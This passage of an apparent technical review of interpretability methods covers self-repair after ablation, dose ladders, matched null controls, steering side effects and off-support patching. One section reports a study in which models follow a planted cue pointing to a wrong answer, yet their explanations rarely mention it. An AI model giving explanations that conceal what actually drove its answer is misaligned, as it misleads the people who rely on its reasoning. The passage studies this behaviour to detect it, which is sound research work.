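For the first pair, m is 2.5 and Δ is −3, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 2.5/(−3) = −1.67. For the second, m is 3.5 and Δ is −1, so the dose is −7. Zero ablation moves the activation 1.33 times as far as a swap with the partner would in the first pair, and four times as far in the second. It can also move the activation in the wrong direction. If the input is the statement with an activation of 1, whose partner has 4, zero ablation gives a dose of +1.67, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

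### Measuring a component inside the altered run

Ahmad and colleagues used a nested intervention to measure how a later unit, such as an MLP neuron, responds to the dose:

1. Run the original statement with the core set to dose λ, and record the outcome.
2. Run the partner statement with its core also at dose λ, measured from the partner's own activation, and save the later unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the later unit with the saved activation, and record the outcome again.
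4. Subtract the second outcome from the first.

The result is the unit's contribution, E(λ), to the right verdict. The core is at the same dose in both outcomes, so the damage from changing it cancels out. At a dose of 0, the core has the same value for both statements, so any remaining contribution comes from information that reaches the unit by other routes.

Between −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

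E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is the same for true and false statements, but the intercept, own, may differ. For neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2, on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. Its fitted contribution is −1.06 in the unedited run, −0.33 when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and +0.40 when the core carries the opposite signal. Across the ladder of doses, the neuron's opposition shrinks steadily and then turns into support, although an ablation study might describe it as a backup that switches on.

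Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the weights through which the unit reads the stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This match can be computed without prompts, but it does not predict the slope's sign, and it correlated about as strongly with a unit's ordinary effect as with the size of its slope.

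The line, fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1, predicted the contributions at −½ and +½ with an out-of-sample R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. But the new doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would do fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements reduced the line's squared error, measured in standard errors, by a factor of about four, and a quadratic reduced it by a factor of about six. The evidence supports a smooth and roughly proportional response better than an exact line. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the line does not apply to the doses of −1.67 and −7 in the zero-ablation example.

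The ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about units in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The verdict experiments also cover only one task and one token position.

They repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using the Name Movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7, a Negative Name Mover that suppresses the name the model is about to predict, had the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127, for a backup head. Of the other three heads, L10H1 and L10H6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero. L11H10's response was curved, but it became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled L10H7, which carried most of the core's signal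 to L11H10.

The separation between reachable and unreachable heads was less stable. When the fit left out the unedited run, two reachable heads no longer passed and one unreachable head started to pass. Mean ablation of the two Name Movers had a median dose near 0, as intended, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. Uneven doses like these may have caused some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

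### Standing opposition or a reaction to damage

The meaning of a small ablation effect depends on whether later layers were already compensating before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits, but removing it causes a loss of only 0.5. If later layers were already subtracting 1.5 in response to the head, its net contribution in the ordinary run was 0.5, and the ablation measured it correctly. If later layers started adding 1.5 only after the head was removed, the head contributed 2.0 in the ordinary run, and the ablation understated its importance.

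Runs without any intervention provide independent evidence that layers oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the vectors from neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Vectors from more distant layers did not. The opposition between neighbouring layers was absent early in training and appeared during pretraining.

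When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition to it rose or fell almost linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's vector pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in early layers. A straight line with a positive intercept would produce this reversal even without a reaction to damage. However, Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal creates states the model does not normally enter, so a separate mechanism could be responsible.

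In the cases with clear opposition, the next layer almost fully cancelled some directions in the previous layer's output and reinforced others by about half. A patch along a cancelled direction might therefore disappear one layer later, while an equally large patch along a reinforced direction would grow. This could help explain why steering often requires adding very large vectors.

But GPT-2 was one of the two model families without this opposition between neighbouring layers, so such opposition cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. The evidence for standing opposition in that circuit comes mainly from individual heads such as L10H7.

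A head with a negative slope counts as a "counterweight", but it can still support the right answer. For example, a head with an intercept of +0.3 and a slope of −0.1 contributes +0.2 in the ordinary run and +0.4 after a full swap, so it supports the right answer throughout. The slope shows that the head's contribution depends on the core's signal before any damage, which is evidence against a switch that turns on only at some threshold. However, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the ordinary run but activates under ablation.

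### Searching for backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way to find components that matter more after an ablation, whichever explanation is right. The experimenter supplies a primary set, such as the three Name Movers, and scores every other head:

1. Run the unedited model and record its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate head by itself and record the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and use the resulting logits as a new reference.
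4. Ablate the primary set together with each candidate, and record the change from the new reference.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from its size in step 4.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the unedited probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally gives a size of zero. With 141 candidate heads, the method takes 284 passes over the prompts. It needs no gradients and no labels for the right answers.

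The subtraction in step 5 separates heads whose importance grew from heads that were already important. In the IOI circuit, the resulting score ranked the eight documented backup heads above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The size of the effect after removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758, and the best score from the unedited model gave 0.665. When the experimenters instead removed other sets of three heads with similar overall effects, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so recovery depended on which heads they removed. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the original AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983, so normalisation was not the source of the signal.

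A high score is not enough to show self-repair. If M were the primary set in the OR network, B would score highly although its output never changes. The freezing test checks whether outputs changed. With the Name Movers ablated, freezing the eight documented backups at their original outputs lowered the IOI logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. These heads had therefore changed their outputs in ways that supported the answer.

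The documented backup heads already made a combined direct contribution of 0.57 logits in the unedited model, which rose to 1.68 after the removal. This contribution also grew as the experimenters removed one, two and then three Name Movers. The gradual rise fits an ongoing dependence on the Name Movers better than a single switch, although several heads that switch on at different thresholds could produce a similar average.

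When the Name Movers were removed, the primary circuit's response differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18. But the effect of removing those heads on the model's output was less similar to that of removing the documented backups, and there was more damage on unrelated text. A circuit can therefore come close to the full model on this measure and still contain the wrong heads.

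Results beyond the documented backups were weaker. In 11 of 12 tests that used other primary sets or prompts, the scores correlated positively with how much each head compensated, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected induction heads completed a circuit better than random heads did, and in five of the eight they also did better than the model's next most typical induction heads. The method also needs an already identified primary set, so it cannot discover a redundant mechanism from scratch.

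### Recovery from a corrupted prompt

Replacing part of the input removes no components, but the output can stay the same because the rest of the text carries the same information. In "The king adjusted his crown and said that", changing "king" to "queen" leaves "his" in place, and the model may still continue with "he". Similarly, a reasoning model can regenerate a sentence that an experimenter deleted.

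Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models keep giving the right answer after part of the prompt becomes unreadable or misleading. They trained small transformers without MLPs on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then corrupted some of the numbers. These models often recovered, although they had trained only on clean sequences. Garg and Beck also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions in which they had deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer.

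Garg and Beck copied activations from a clean run into the corrupted run, one group of positions at a time, to find where the corruption mattered. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an uncorrupted position had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the final position. The same shift occurred in larger models.

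The shift to the final position shows that a patch at the edited word has little effect in later layers, but it does not alone demonstrate repair. The model's answer is computed from the final position, so the effects of any changed word must end up there even without repair.

Ablating half or all of the attention heads in a single layer of the small model left average accuracy close to normal, so recovery from corrupted numbers did not depend on one set of specialised heads in one layer. In the IOI task, by contrast, a few identified backup heads did much of the compensating. A more ordinary explanation for the recovery would be that the uncorrupted numbers still determine the pattern, in which case the text contains redundant information and the network need not be repairing itself.

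A linear probe on the first layer's activations partly predicted whether a model would recover, identifying failures with an average AUROC of 0.78. A linear approximation of the corruption's effect on the output was also less accurate in failed cases. By the final layer, its error at full displacement was six to eight times as large as in successful cases. Training the small model on moderately corrupted sequences reduced this error and raised the amount of corruption it could tolerate while maintaining 50% accuracy from 40% to 90%. These results link recovery to an approximately linear response, but they don't establish that linearity causes recovery.

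An unchanged output is therefore ambiguous until the experimenter has edited every part of the input that reveals the target variable. If the model still predicts "he" after both "king" and "his" have been changed, redundant text is a less likely explanation. Probing later positions would show whether the model still represents the original gender there.

### Joint ablation, path cuts and dose ladders

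Joint ablation tests whether one set of components matters more when another is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the Name Movers together with their eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. This shows redundancy, but it cannot distinguish overdetermination from self-repair, because both make the joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. Freezing can distinguish them and also measure how much a particular group of components compensates.

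Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combined freezing with a full breakdown of the gap between direct and observed loss. They ablated heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task and divided the gap into three parts: weaker suppression of the name, changes in the contributions of all other components, and the final normalisation. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced a gap of 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the remaining 0.14. Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights resemble weaker suppression, which made up only a third of the compensation in this model.

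Gupta and colleagues then compared models of different sizes at roughly equal direct losses and froze the heads that had compensated:

| Pythia model | Direct loss | Observed loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better without the heads, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would have missed their role. In the largest model, about two thirds of the direct loss remained. A null result from a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one, at least on this task. In the 2.8B model, freezing both groups made the loss twice as large as the direct loss, so the components left free must have added to the damage. This was not visible in the net figure for self-repair.

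A path cut tests the route by which one component affects another. It removes a head's output only from the input of selected later heads, not from the whole network. When Gupta and colleagues did this, the suppressing heads suppressed less, so they depend on the copied name directly. The backup heads barely changed, although they had contributed more after full ablation. Their response to full ablation must therefore depend on other changes in the network, perhaps in components between the ablated heads and the backups. A path cut that removes only the direct connection can miss this kind of compensation.

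A dose ladder, which repeats the intervention at three or more strengths, can distinguish a gradual response from a threshold, provided that the doses stay between the two natural activations and are close enough together to reveal a bend. It does not identify the route by which the core affects a unit, because the nested intervention measures the unit's response to everything the core changes. If a backup's contribution stayed flat at small doses and then rose sharply, that would be evidence for the switch that Ahmad and colleagues did not find. A path cut at the same doses could then show whether the switch responds to the core directly or to something between them.

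## Controls for specificity

A change in the output can be as ambiguous as no change. Suppose that copying the "queen" vector into the "king" run lowers the logit difference between "he" and "she" from 3 to 1. The change in gender could explain the drop, but so could the loss of a vector that later layers need, or any other difference between the two words. An experimenter can check by repeating the patch with a matched null, a similar intervention at the same site that carries no information about gender. If the null lowers the logit difference by 1.4, only 0.6 of the drop of 2 depends on gender.

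Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, defines specificity as this difference:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀),

where Δ is the effect on the outcome, I_C is the real intervention on a variable C, and I₀ is the matched null. The null should match the real intervention in everything else that could affect the outcome, and the experimenter should measure and report whatever it fails to match. The two effects also need a direct comparison on the same prompts. One effect can be statistically significant and the other not, even though the difference between them is well within the noise.

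| Null | What it shares with the real intervention | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal norm | Size and site | Any disturbance of this size changes the output |
| Direction matched to the activation covariance | Size, site and the directions in which activations usually vary | Any typical variation changes the output |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | Training examples and fitting procedure | The procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |
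| Neutral donor | Length and layout of the donor prompt | Activations from any other run change the output |
| Donor with another value of the variable | Everything except the value | The output responds to a foreign activation, not to its value |
| Components matched on general importance | Layer, type and importance for ordinary text | Disabling any equally important components has this effect |

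### Random directions and output language

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used random directions to test whether one direction in the residual stream controls the language of a model's replies. Srivastav computed the main directions in which activations vary and picked the one that best separated sentences in two languages. With this direction added at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, 99.4% of the characters in replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with almost none without steering and 2.7% with a random vector of the same length. For Chinese prompts, steering towards English lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%.

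General disruption therefore cannot explain the switch at these settings. But random vectors made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. A disturbed model may fall back on English, so a shift into English is weaker evidence of specific control than a shift into Chinese.

A random direction is also a weak control. In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, as in Qwen 3.5-2B, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, with any given direction. If later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, a random vector barely overlaps with them, and almost any direction derived from real activations might have a larger effect. A covariance-matched direction is usually a stricter control because it lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary on real text.

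### Ablations of equal size

Ablation also needs a null, because some places in a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which scan an image's patches in sequence. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds x̄ − x to the residual stream. Their null adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the disturbance has the same size and location but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy lost under the real ablation minus that lost under the null.

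In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, ablating the attention block L2B4 reduced accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. The shuffled null reduced it even further, by 1.29 points, although an ordinary ablation study would rank L2B4 as the most important block. Across all 12 blocks, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016. The loss depended more on which block was ablated, since ablations of about the same relative size reduced accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

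The test could detect content in other networks. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, a real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than its null. Single ablations did much more damage overall in DeiT-Small, an average of 2.10 points compared with 0.34 in MambaVision-T, so a content effect could be larger there. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, using root mean squares and correcting for noise. This ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T (another attention-only network) and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T and is unusual mainly in how little it is affected by losing any one block.

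Removing all six attention blocks from MambaVision-T lowered its score by 20.58 points, compared with 4.22 when each block's disturbance was shuffled separately. But separate shuffles also destroy the alignment between the blocks' disturbances, and aligned disturbances add up. With one shared shuffle per stage of the network, the drop was 7.81 points. Subtracting this from 20.58 leaves a content effect of 12.77 points, which the separate shuffles would have overstated by about 3.6.

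The result of a single shuffle can also be misleading. For the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave a content effect of +1.65 points, while the average over ten shuffles was +0.32.

### A cue that explanations rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh used several kinds of null to study whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on what caused the answer. The experiment used multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A cue before each question named a wrong option: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The cue raised the rate at which models chose that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B.

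When asked to explain their choice, the models attributed it to the cue in only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases respectively. An explanation could still depend internally on the cue without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh compared each prompt with one whose cue named a different wrong option, X′, while keeping X as the answer to be explained.

The outcome is how far an intervention moves the probabilities for the explanation's first token towards those under the other cue. Let p be the original probabilities, p* those after the intervention, p′ those under the other cue, and u = log p′ − log p. Then

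Δ = ((p* − p) · u) / ((p′ − p) · u).

A value of 0 means the probabilities did not move towards those for the other cue, and 1 means they moved as far as changing the cue itself moves them. Eftekharizadeh measured this outcome with three methods and set the rules for judging the results before analysing the test data.

Component attribution ranks components by how much of a cue's effect they carry. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of that cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same type from the same layers. For the cue's effect on the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on an independent set, below the required 2. The random components did not match the top ones in measured importance, although Eftekharizadeh's standard requires this. Matching them would probably have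 lowered the ratio further.

Transport copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. A donor with the original cue gave a Δ of 0.194, which looks like a substantial effect, but a donor with the other cue gave 0.189. The two results split into a generic part G and a cue-specific part C:

G = (Δ_X + Δ_X′) / 2 = 0.1915

C = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X) / 2 = −0.0025

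Almost all of the effect was generic. The prompts were misaligned, so the patch had copied activations from the cue's tokens onto tokens of the question. Eftekharizadeh then fixed the alignment by using a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". G fell to −0.005 and C to −0.001, and both intervals included zero. A sham cue naming an option that did not exist gave a G of −0.053, whose interval excluded zero, and a C of 0.001. An unusual donor can therefore clearly change the output without carrying any information about the variable being tested.

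### A direction and its shuffled twin

The main method looked for directions that encode which option the cue named. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the residual-stream vector under cue X from the vector under cue X′, at the last token before the answer. The model of these differences is

difference = β_X′ − β_X + noise,

with one vector β per option. The direction for a pair of options is β_X′ − β_X, rescaled to length 1. Fitted on four fifths of the questions, the β vectors predicted the differences on the rest with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, so the cue was almost perfectly recoverable.

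Two edits then tested whether the explanation used this information. Erasing removed the vector's component along the cue direction, and replacing set that component to its value under the other cue. Each edit was also made along two control directions, a covariance-matched random direction and a direction fitted after randomly relabelling the options separately for each question. The cue direction passed if the 95% interval for its effect excluded zero and the control direction's effect was both within 0.10 of zero and less than half as large, judged by the upper end of the ratio's interval.

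| Model | R² | Edit with the clearest effect | Effect (Δ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | neither | about 0 | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | replacing | 0.0001 | Detectable but tiny, with unequal edit sizes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | erasing | 0.0028 | Mostly reproduced by shuffled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | replacing | 0.0005 | Passes, but with unequal edit sizes |

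In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction had a larger effect than the covariance-matched null in all three repetitions, so a study with only that control would have reported a specific effect. But the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect with edits of similar size. The cue direction's effect was larger by 0.0007 to 0.0011, and the interval for this difference excluded zero in two of the three repetitions. Some specific effect may therefore remain, but it would be only about a thousandth of the effect of changing the cue.

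Eftekharizadeh added Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules. The cue shifted this model's answers by 29.7 points, less than half the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, but it was just as recoverable. How well a direction can be recovered is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the cue acts. Replacing the component passed the tests against both nulls in all three repetitions.

But the replacements along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled direction, and about twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched direction. This imbalance is hard to avoid because the method picks the direction along which the two prompts differ most, which is where copying in the other prompt's value makes the largest edit.

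The edit to the shuffled direction was about 0.37 times the size of the edit to the cue direction and had 0.16 to 0.23 times its effect. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, an equal edit would have had roughly 0.4 to 0.65 times the effect, which could fall on either side of the limit of one half. The test may also have passed because the model was responding to a disagreement between the cue and the answer it has to explain, and not to the particular option. The original cue agrees with that answer, while the other cue contradicts it.

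### Why a failed control means "not established"

These results don't show that the explanations ignore the cue. Each edit changed one direction at one token position in an early layer, while the sentence containing the cue stayed in the prompt. The model could still access the cue through attention at later tokens, so an edit might have only a tiny effect even if the model relied heavily on the cue. The explanation might also depend on a nonlinear encoding, or on information spread over several positions. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed control as leaving the tested pathway "not established". Passing the control is necessary for a causal claim but not sufficient.

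The choice of outcome also limits what a null result can show. Under greedy decoding, a model writes its most probable token. If an edit changes the probabilities of "the" and "an" from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.55 and 0.35, the continuous measure changes but the text stays the same. In one analysis of Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements based on greedy text were exactly zero. An interval from zero to zero in such data is a result of the coarse measure, not evidence that two interventions are equivalent.

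Greedy text can also exaggerate an effect. If a null changes one token, everything after it may change, and a few such cases can produce a large average. Eftekharizadeh therefore judged specificity only by the continuous outcome. The study also did not enlarge the edits until the text changed, because that would have been a search for a positive result. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the questions used to finalise the design (interval excluding zero) and −0.0006 on the test questions (interval including zero).

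### Reassigning the answer letters

All of these nulls can miss a second variable that always changes together with the target. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested steering directions for social judgements. The prompts described a behaviour in context, such as a chef or an engineer cooking food on a boat, and asked whether it was taboo, normal or expected. During extraction of the directions, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A direction meant to represent "expected" might therefore just make the model more likely to output the letter C, whatever it stands for. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it scrambles the letter and the judgement together.

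They kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters. Suppose C originally meant expected, but now A means expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering towards "expected" should favour A if the direction controls the judgement, and C if it controls the letter. With the original letters, steering shifted the score by 4.63 in log-likelihood, averaged over four models. After five different reassignments, the shift towards the original letter was 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effects of random directions of equal norm, but that control had not revealed that steering followed the letters more than the meanings.

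They then changed the order of the answers and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect carried over from C to Z and 3, though more weakly, and did not depend mainly on an answer's row. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, with a larger shift for meaning (2.20) than for the original symbol's place in the sequence (1.55). On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, meaning had the larger effect under all five reassignments. A confound in one model or task may therefore not appear in another.

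The letter effect also depended on where they extracted the direction. Directions extracted just before the answer shifted the probabilities towards the original letter by 0.218, while directions extracted before the model had read the answer options shifted them by only 0.004. A part of the direction with 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this part did not strengthen the effect on meaning, so it had not been masking a strong judgement signal.

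An answer's probability before the intervention can also be a confound. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when it was wrong. Testing only questions that the model tends to get right would hide this.

An intervention can also affect multiple-choice scores and open-ended replies differently. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. The refusal direction greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in open-ended replies. The sycophancy direction increased sycophancy only in open-ended replies.

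### Whether other attributes stay unchanged

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues, uses two scores to measure whether an edit changes only its target. Suppose an experimenter patches activations from a donor run about Tokyo into the representation of Paris, aiming to change only the country. The cause score is the share of cases in which the model gives the donor's country. The isolate score is the share in which other attributes, such as the language, keep their original values. If 90% of the country answers change to the donor's and 60% of the other answers stay the same, the scores are 0.90 and 0.60, and the benchmark averages them to 0.75.

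Canby and colleagues' selectivity score measures side effects with a probe on the activations, while RAVEL measures them in the model's answers. RAVEL's method comes closer to measuring what the model uses, but it can penalise a precise edit. If a model derives a city's language from its country, changing only the represented country will also change the model's answer about the language, which counts as a side effect.

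Srivastav's steering experiments show why side effects need to be measured separately. Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92.0% of 200 science questions correctly without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98.0% of them and lowered its accuracy to 80.5%. Much of this loss came from replies without a valid final answer, since accuracy was 92.5% among the valid ones. Strong steering produced Chinese reasoning every time but no valid answers, so it would have seemed the best setting if only language had been measured.

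Side effects can also be hard to anticipate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour might strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared prompting with several steering methods on two models. By its main measure, any activation steering method that was more effective than prompting also had greater side effects.

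### What the nulls leave unmatched

One objection to these controls is that no null can match the real intervention in everything except the target variable. For instance, Eftekharizadeh's shuffled labels produced three to four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real labels. But in a check of 3,000 shuffles, every one still linked all the options together, so the shuffled directions were at least as well determined as the real ones.

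A more basic problem with the shuffled-label null is that relabelling the options leaves the measured differences between activations unchanged, so each shuffled direction is still a combination of real differences between cues. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacements along the shuffled direction were more than four times as large as those along the covariance-matched one. The two prompts therefore still differed considerably along the shuffled direction, which suggests that it retains some information about the cue. Part of the 61% to 76% that the shuffled direction reproduced in Llama-3.2-3B may then be a real effect of the cue. If so, the failed control would be evidence against specificity to one pair of options, but weaker evidence against any use of the cue.

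Kousar and Zia's shuffled null can err in the other direction, because it moves large values into channels that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the null lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second null that keeps every value in its channel but flips the signs of about half of them. The other half are the same as in the real ablation, so this null may be too similar to it. Despite their different weaknesses, both nulls gave average content effects close to zero in MambaVision-T (−0.016 and −0.005 points).

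Eftekharizadeh answers the objection by auditing what remains unmatched, starting with the size of each edit. Two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes. If an activation is (3, 1), erasing its component along the first axis removes 3, while erasing its component along the second removes 1. The audit compares directions v by the size of the component that erasure removes, |h · v|, and the size of the change that replacement makes, |(h′ − h) · v|, where h is the original activation and h′ is the activation under the other cue.

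An imbalance weakens a result only if it could have produced that result. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasures along the covariance-matched direction were about 1.9 times as large as those along the cue direction. Larger edits usually have larger effects, so this imbalance should have favoured the covariance-matched direction and is unlikely to explain why the cue direction had the larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the cue direction received the larger replacements, so edit size could explain its advantage. An audit covers only the differences that someone thought to measure. Comparing edit sizes would not have revealed that Gao and colleagues' directions followed the letter C.

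## States that no natural input produces

A matched null, like the patch it controls for, inserts an outside value into a run whose other activations come from the original text. If no sentence produces that combination, the output in either case may depend on parts of the network that do nothing on real text.

### Support and overlap

The support of a layer is the set of internal states that the layer reaches on inputs from a stated distribution. Any state outside this set is off-support. Whether a state is off-support therefore depends on the distribution. An ABC prompt, with three unrelated names, can produce a state outside the support of IOI prompts but inside that of English text in general. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the support of the class that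 the patch was meant to produce. For example, if a patch is meant to make the subject female, a state that occurs only with male subjects would be divergent.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict. Only finitely many prompts of a given length exist, so the support is a finite set of points, and almost every partial patch produces a state outside it. Researchers therefore treat the support as a continuous region, which they estimate from a sample of natural states, and they must partly choose where its boundary lies.

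Causal inference from observational data has a similar requirement, called overlap or positivity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* defines it as every level of a treatment having a probability above zero among people with the same values of the covariates that the analysis adjusts for. The requirement can fail by chance, for example if hardly anyone in a study starts attending religious services every week. It can also fail because some people cannot receive the treatment. Someone born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* states that the causal effect is then undefined.

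In a patching experiment, the vector at the patched site corresponds to the treatment and the other activations to the covariates. Overlap fails if natural text never pairs a "queen" vector with activations computed from "king". The effect of the patch is still well defined, because the experimenter can force the combination and the network will compute an output from it. The experimenter extrapolates later, when using that effect to explain how the network processes ordinary sentences.

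Replacing a head's whole output doesn't avoid the problem. In an idealised case that Kadu and colleagues analyse, head A feeds head B, and their outputs satisfy b = ma + c. If m is 1, c is 0 and nothing else affects B, natural inputs produce (a, b) pairs such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). Patching B alone gives (1, 3), which no natural input produces. Two explanations of the network that differ only by a term proportional to b − ma − c make the same predictions on every natural input, because that term is then zero. Only an experiment that creates unnatural pairs can distinguish them, and the difference is irrelevant to how the network behaves on natural inputs.

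### Combining two states from the same class

A patch can leave the support even when both runs belong to the same class. Suppose that the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The donor's state is c + (r, 0) and the original state is c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the donor and keeps the second gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

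√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 1.41r. Each coordinate is within its natural range, and only the combination is new.

Some patches in the example must leave the disc, but only about 9% do if both states are drawn uniformly from it. Grant and colleagues also prove that every such patch stays within a set of states only if each possible value of one coordinate occurs with each possible combination of the others. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The condition is close to the overlap requirement.

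Whether a patch leaves the support depends on which directions the experimenter patches. For example, if a box-shaped support is turned by 45 degrees, patches along the original coordinates can produce points outside it.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns these directions from data. The experimenter starts with a simple high-level model of the task. For IOI, this model might have a variable for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. DAS then searches for a subspace of the activations that acts like this variable.

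Let h_original and h_donor be the activations at the site in the two runs. DAS learns an invertible linear map 𝒜 into new coordinates. A diagonal matrix D has ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros for the rest, and I is the identity matrix. The patched activation is

ĥ = 𝒜⁻¹( (I − D) 𝒜(h_original) + D 𝒜(h_donor) ).

This formula converts both activations to the new coordinates, takes the variable's coordinates from the donor and the rest from the original, and converts the result back. For a single direction v of length 1, with 𝒜 a rotation, it becomes

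ĥ = h_original + (v · h_donor − v · h_original) v.

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the original activation is (1, 3) and the donor activation is (5, 1). Their values along v are 3.0 and 3.8, so the patch adds 0.8v to the original activation and gives (1.48, 3.64).

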